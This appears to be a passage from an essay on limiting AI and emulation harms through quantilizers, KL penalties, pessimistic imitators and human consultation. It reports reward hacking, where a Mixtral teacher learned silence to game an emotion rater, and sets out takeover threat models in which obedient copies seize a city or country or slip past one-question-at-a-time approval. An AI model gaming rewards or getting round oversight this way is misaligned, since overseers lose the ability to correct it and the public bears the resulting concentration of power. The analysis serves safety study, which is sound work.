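A quantilizer can limit hidden harms without anyone knowing what they are. For example, a system told to reduce cancer could succeed by giving people another fatal disease. Hardly anyone would do this, so a quantilizer is unlikely to do it either, even if doing so would score highly. It is also unlikely to build a more ruthless AI to do its work, if people would find that bizarre. According to MIRI, no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves more.

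The guarantee covers only one decision. If the person causes a disaster once in a billion decisions, a quantilizer that takes the top 1% causes one at most once in ten million. Suppose a million copies run at s = 100 and each makes one important decision per subjective day. Together they make 100 million decisions per real day. Plain copies would then cause a disaster about every ten days, and quantilized copies would cause up to ten a day.

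If each disaster comes from a single decision, the cost is still at most a hundred times the person's. It can grow much faster when the harm comes from a series of decisions. Suppose gaining control of a company takes ten moves, and at each one a person has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the move that adds most to their influence. The person makes all ten in a row once in ten billion attempts. A quantilizer that ranks moves by influence and takes the top tenth makes all ten every time, although no single move is unusual for a person. Over m such decisions the limit weakens to

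(1/q)ᵐ

times the person's probability. To keep this at 100 over a thousand decisions, q would have to be about 0.995, so the quantilizer could discard only the worst half per cent of options each time. It would then be little better than a plain imitator.

Operators could instead rank entire plans and pick from the top 1%, which restores the original limit. But the system could then achieve only what the best 1% of the person's own plans would. This might be enough for organising a warehouse, but not for curing cancer. MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad expected results, as the decisions of a powerful group often would.

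### Staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models use a similar safeguard. When they reward a text predictor, which is an imitator of sorts, for good answers, they subtract a penalty that grows as it moves away from the original imitator. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best agent under such a penalty is the imitator with its probabilities reweighted:

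P(agent does x) = P(imitator does x) × e^(reward for x) / Z

Reward is in units of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the imitator would take some strange action once in a million times, and that action earns 10 more than any other. The factor e¹⁰ is about 22,000, so the agent takes the action about 2% of the time. If the action earns 20 more, the factor is about 485 million and the agent takes it almost every time.

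In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and colleagues found a serious weakness in this safeguard. Cohen and Hutter are also the two who defend plain imitation. Developers want the agent to stay close to a trusted person, but they can only keep it close to a model of that person. Suppose the person never presses a certain button, and the imitator, which can't be sure of this, presses it 1% of the time. The person's divergence from the imitator is about 0.01, and an agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it. But the agent's divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes does what the person never does.

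The problem is worst in new situations. For any theory of how the person behaves, there is a slightly longer theory in which they behave that way until some event happens for the first time, and then pursue a particular goal by any means. Both theories fit the past equally well. An ideal imitator has to take the longer one seriously, and an agent can exploit this. Cohen and colleagues proved that some agent achieves nearly the highest possible reward after the event while keeping

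KL(agent ‖ imitator) ≤ K(goal) + K(event) + K(target) + d

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes each thing, "target" is a number the agent needs to aim for a given reward, and d is a small constant. If the longer theory takes 20 more bits to describe, the agent pays about 14 nats once and may then pursue the goal indefinitely.

The formula for the limit doesn't include the amount of training data. More data helps only by covering more of the simple events, so that the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe, and this happens extraordinarily slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this slow progress to that of self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. A society of fast copies would itself produce many unprecedented events, such as the first day on which copies outnumber the human staff.

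The theorem concerns an idealised imitator that no computer could run, so Cohen and colleagues also tested a real language model, Mixtral. One copy played a teacher and another played a student. The teacher's reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers limited the teacher's total divergence from the original model over the whole conversation to either 10 or 20 nats.

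With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, and a program that rates emotion scored the silence as neutral, which earned half the maximum score. The teacher used much of its 20 nats at the start to get the student to go silent, and once both were silent, staying silent used almost none. The teacher also stopped leaving blank lines, which made room for more turns. With 10 nats, it produced this silence only part of the time.

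A budget of 10 nats lets an agent commit fully to anything the imitator would do at least once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would repeatedly ignore a student saying things like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations. The agent had found behaviour that was likely enough under its model of people but that real people would hardly ever show. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the original teacher above the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. Nothing terrible happened in the experiment. It didn't test whether the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple, which is another assumption the theorem needs.

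In a longer conversation with the same budget, the 20-nat teacher was silent more often, even though its average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track total divergence rather than the average. A low average can also add up quickly for fast copies. At 0.001 nats per action, a copy that acts once a minute for eight hours a day accumulates 20 nats of divergence in 42 subjective days, which is ten hours of real time at s = 100.

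Measuring closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two agents give to any outcome, can make the problem worse. Limiting an agent to a distance of 1% from a human imitation would let it do the most rewarding thing 1% of the time, even if the imitation were perfect and the person would never do that thing.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator, which keeps all the plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose one model gives a 70% chance that the person sends an email, and another gives 40%. The imitator sends it with probability 40%. The models' chances of not sending it are 30% and 60%, so the imitator refrains with probability 30%. It asks for help in the remaining 30% of cases. If the imitator keeps the true model, which is very likely with suitable settings,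 an agent that stays close to the imitator stays at least as close to the person and never does anything the person would never do.

Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, and an agent that has to act so much like a person may not become much more capable than people. Even a perfect version would only compare one agent's actions with one person's, so it would not flag the city administrator's copies for requesting access that she would have requested herself.

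### What holds people back

The administrator's good character is only one reason she has never taken over a city. People get tired and run out of money. Their helpers refuse or inform on them, the police may arrive, and rivals have time to react. Copies of her would have the same character but fewer of these restraints.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains how fatigue and dissent could disappear together. Operators could save an emulation when it is rested and working at its best, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy when the job is done. This might multiply output several times over on tasks that take less than an hour, but the copies would have to accept deletion. Shulman calls a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims a "superorganism".

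Some people might accept deletion willingly. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone with that view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Operators could also test millions of copies for loyalty and build the next generation from the most loyal.

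Restarting copies each day, which seemed a way to keep them faithful to their originals, would also keep them loyal. A human soldier can come to doubt an order over months of service, but a copy that returns to the same saved state every evening has no time to develop such doubts. Shulman expected that rulers could staff an army, a police force and a civil service with billions of these copies, including one to watch each resident. Rulers could use them to enforce a liberal constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent. Human dictators depend on officials who might refuse orders, but a ruler with copies chosen for obedience could seize a country even if every copy behaved exactly as its original would.

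Superorganisms might also risk more in war. In Shulman's example, a country can destroy its enemy, but the enemy's retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. If the attackers were ordinary people, each would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could build new hardware and restore its lost members from saved copies, so for its members the loss would be like an ordinary day's deletions.

Competition could spread such groups even if few people wanted them. Copying would drive wages down to the cost of running a copy, and a modest advantage in productivity would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for hardware. A country that banned them might fall behind one that didn't, especially if economies doubled every few weeks, as Shulman thought possible.

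Cost would still limit the copies for a time. Willison's price implies that OpenAI's mathematical agents cost roughly $7 per agent-hour, and at that rate a million agents running all year would cost about $61 billion. Copies that could steal computing power wouldn't have to pay. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computers, and is more likely to destabilise world politics if processing time is easy to steal. They tentatively favoured open research, but warned that it could be more dangerous if computers can't be made secure.

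Eckersley and Sandberg also thought it safer for emulation to arrive early, because slow processors would make the change gradual and leave other people time to react. Processors have improved much since 2014, so some of that benefit is gone. The first human emulations might still be slow and hard to steal, if the 2026 memo on emulation is right about how much hardware they need. Learned imitators would probably need far less hardware, so security matters more for them.

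### Whether the copies would act as one

Superorganisms are powerful only if their members keep the same aims. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that they would. Evolution and business both produce close cooperation in small groups and much less in large ones. The parts of one brain share values more than the members of a species do, and a team shares them more than a nation. Hanson argued that values may not be separate from the rest of a mind, so copies that adapt to different work may come to want different things. Finding and removing these differences could take a lot of resources.

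Restarting every copy from one saved state would avoid this, but Hanson thought it would greatly reduce innovation. A copy that has spent years learning to design engines can't easily merge with one that has learned to treat patients. If operators keep a single generalist version, it may be worse at each job than a specialist. The choice also affects safety, because copies that specialise have more opportunity to disagree, so keeping them loyal limits how much they can specialise.

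Copies that share an aim may still disagree about how to achieve it. Two copies that both want to save a failing hospital, for example, may close different wards. Hanson also thought emulations could get most of the gains from working together through property, contracts and trade, without special loyalty. A copy could agree before it began, for instance, to stop when it could no longer pay for its hardware. On this view, emulation leads to somewhat larger organisations, but not to one that runs the world.

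This is a good objection to the idea that superorganisms must grow without limit, but it is less reassuring about a group that only has to stay united briefly. Fast copies might carry out a plan in a week, before their aims had much chance to diverge.

Operators could encourage dissent by copying many different people. Suppose 5% of people would report a crime by their colleagues whatever the pressure. If every copy comes from one person, there is a 95% chance that nobody reports it. If the copies come from a hundred people chosen independently, that chance falls to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The hundred would also need a way to reach someone outside the group. None of the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to find one. Operators who wanted obedience could remove this protection by testing the hundred and dropping the ones who would report.

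Trustworthy copies could also help rivals cooperate. Shulman suggests that two countries that distrust each other could send joint teams, made up of copies from both sides, to check that neither was building forbidden weapons. Any member could raise a public alarm independently. The teams could send only short public messages, to prevent hidden codes, and returning each member to a saved state afterwards would stop it from carrying secrets home. This could prevent reckless competition between groups of emulations, but it could also unite them under a single world government, which would be hard to remove if it had bad aims.

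### Slowing the copies and asking people

Physical delays limit even a united group. Under Amdahl's law, the time a plan spends waiting for factories or deliveries limits how much faster thinking can speed it up. The copies also need buildings and electricity. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* notes that emulated people might all live in a few enormous cities, where a few large bombs could kill all of them. This vulnerability is a reason for the copies to be cautious, but it could also be a reason to spread out or to act before anyone could attack.

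Operators have gentler options because they control the speedup. A million copies at s = 1 have no more time than a million employees would, and the authorities can react to them at the usual pace. Operators could reserve high speeds for work that people can check afterwards, such as proofs, and run copies with access to money or infrastructure at human speed. These limits would remove much of the benefit they built the system for, so operators would have to accept that loss even though rivals may not.

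They could also have the copies consult real people when unsure. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help* (2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. If the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class of fairly simple policies, the agent's losses and the rate at which it asks both fall to zero in the long run. The pessimistic imitator also asks less and less often, because the cubes of its probability of asking at each step have a finite sum over time.

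The total number of questions can keep growing even as the rate of asking falls. Suppose the chance of asking at the t-th action is 1/√t, which satisfies the condition on cubes. T actions then produce about 2√T questions. A million copies at s = 100 that each act once per subjective minute take 100 million actions per real minute. If they all learn from every answer, they ask about 20,000 questions in the first minute and two million in the first week. At a minute per answer, about 830 people working 40-hour weeks could answer the first week's questions, and about 350 could answer the second week's.

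This seems practical for such a large project if the copies start slowly enough for people to handle the first rush of questions. But people who see one question at a time could approve every request from the administrator's copies without noticing that the group was taking over the city. Someone also has to consider how much access the copies should have in total, and be able to take some of it back.
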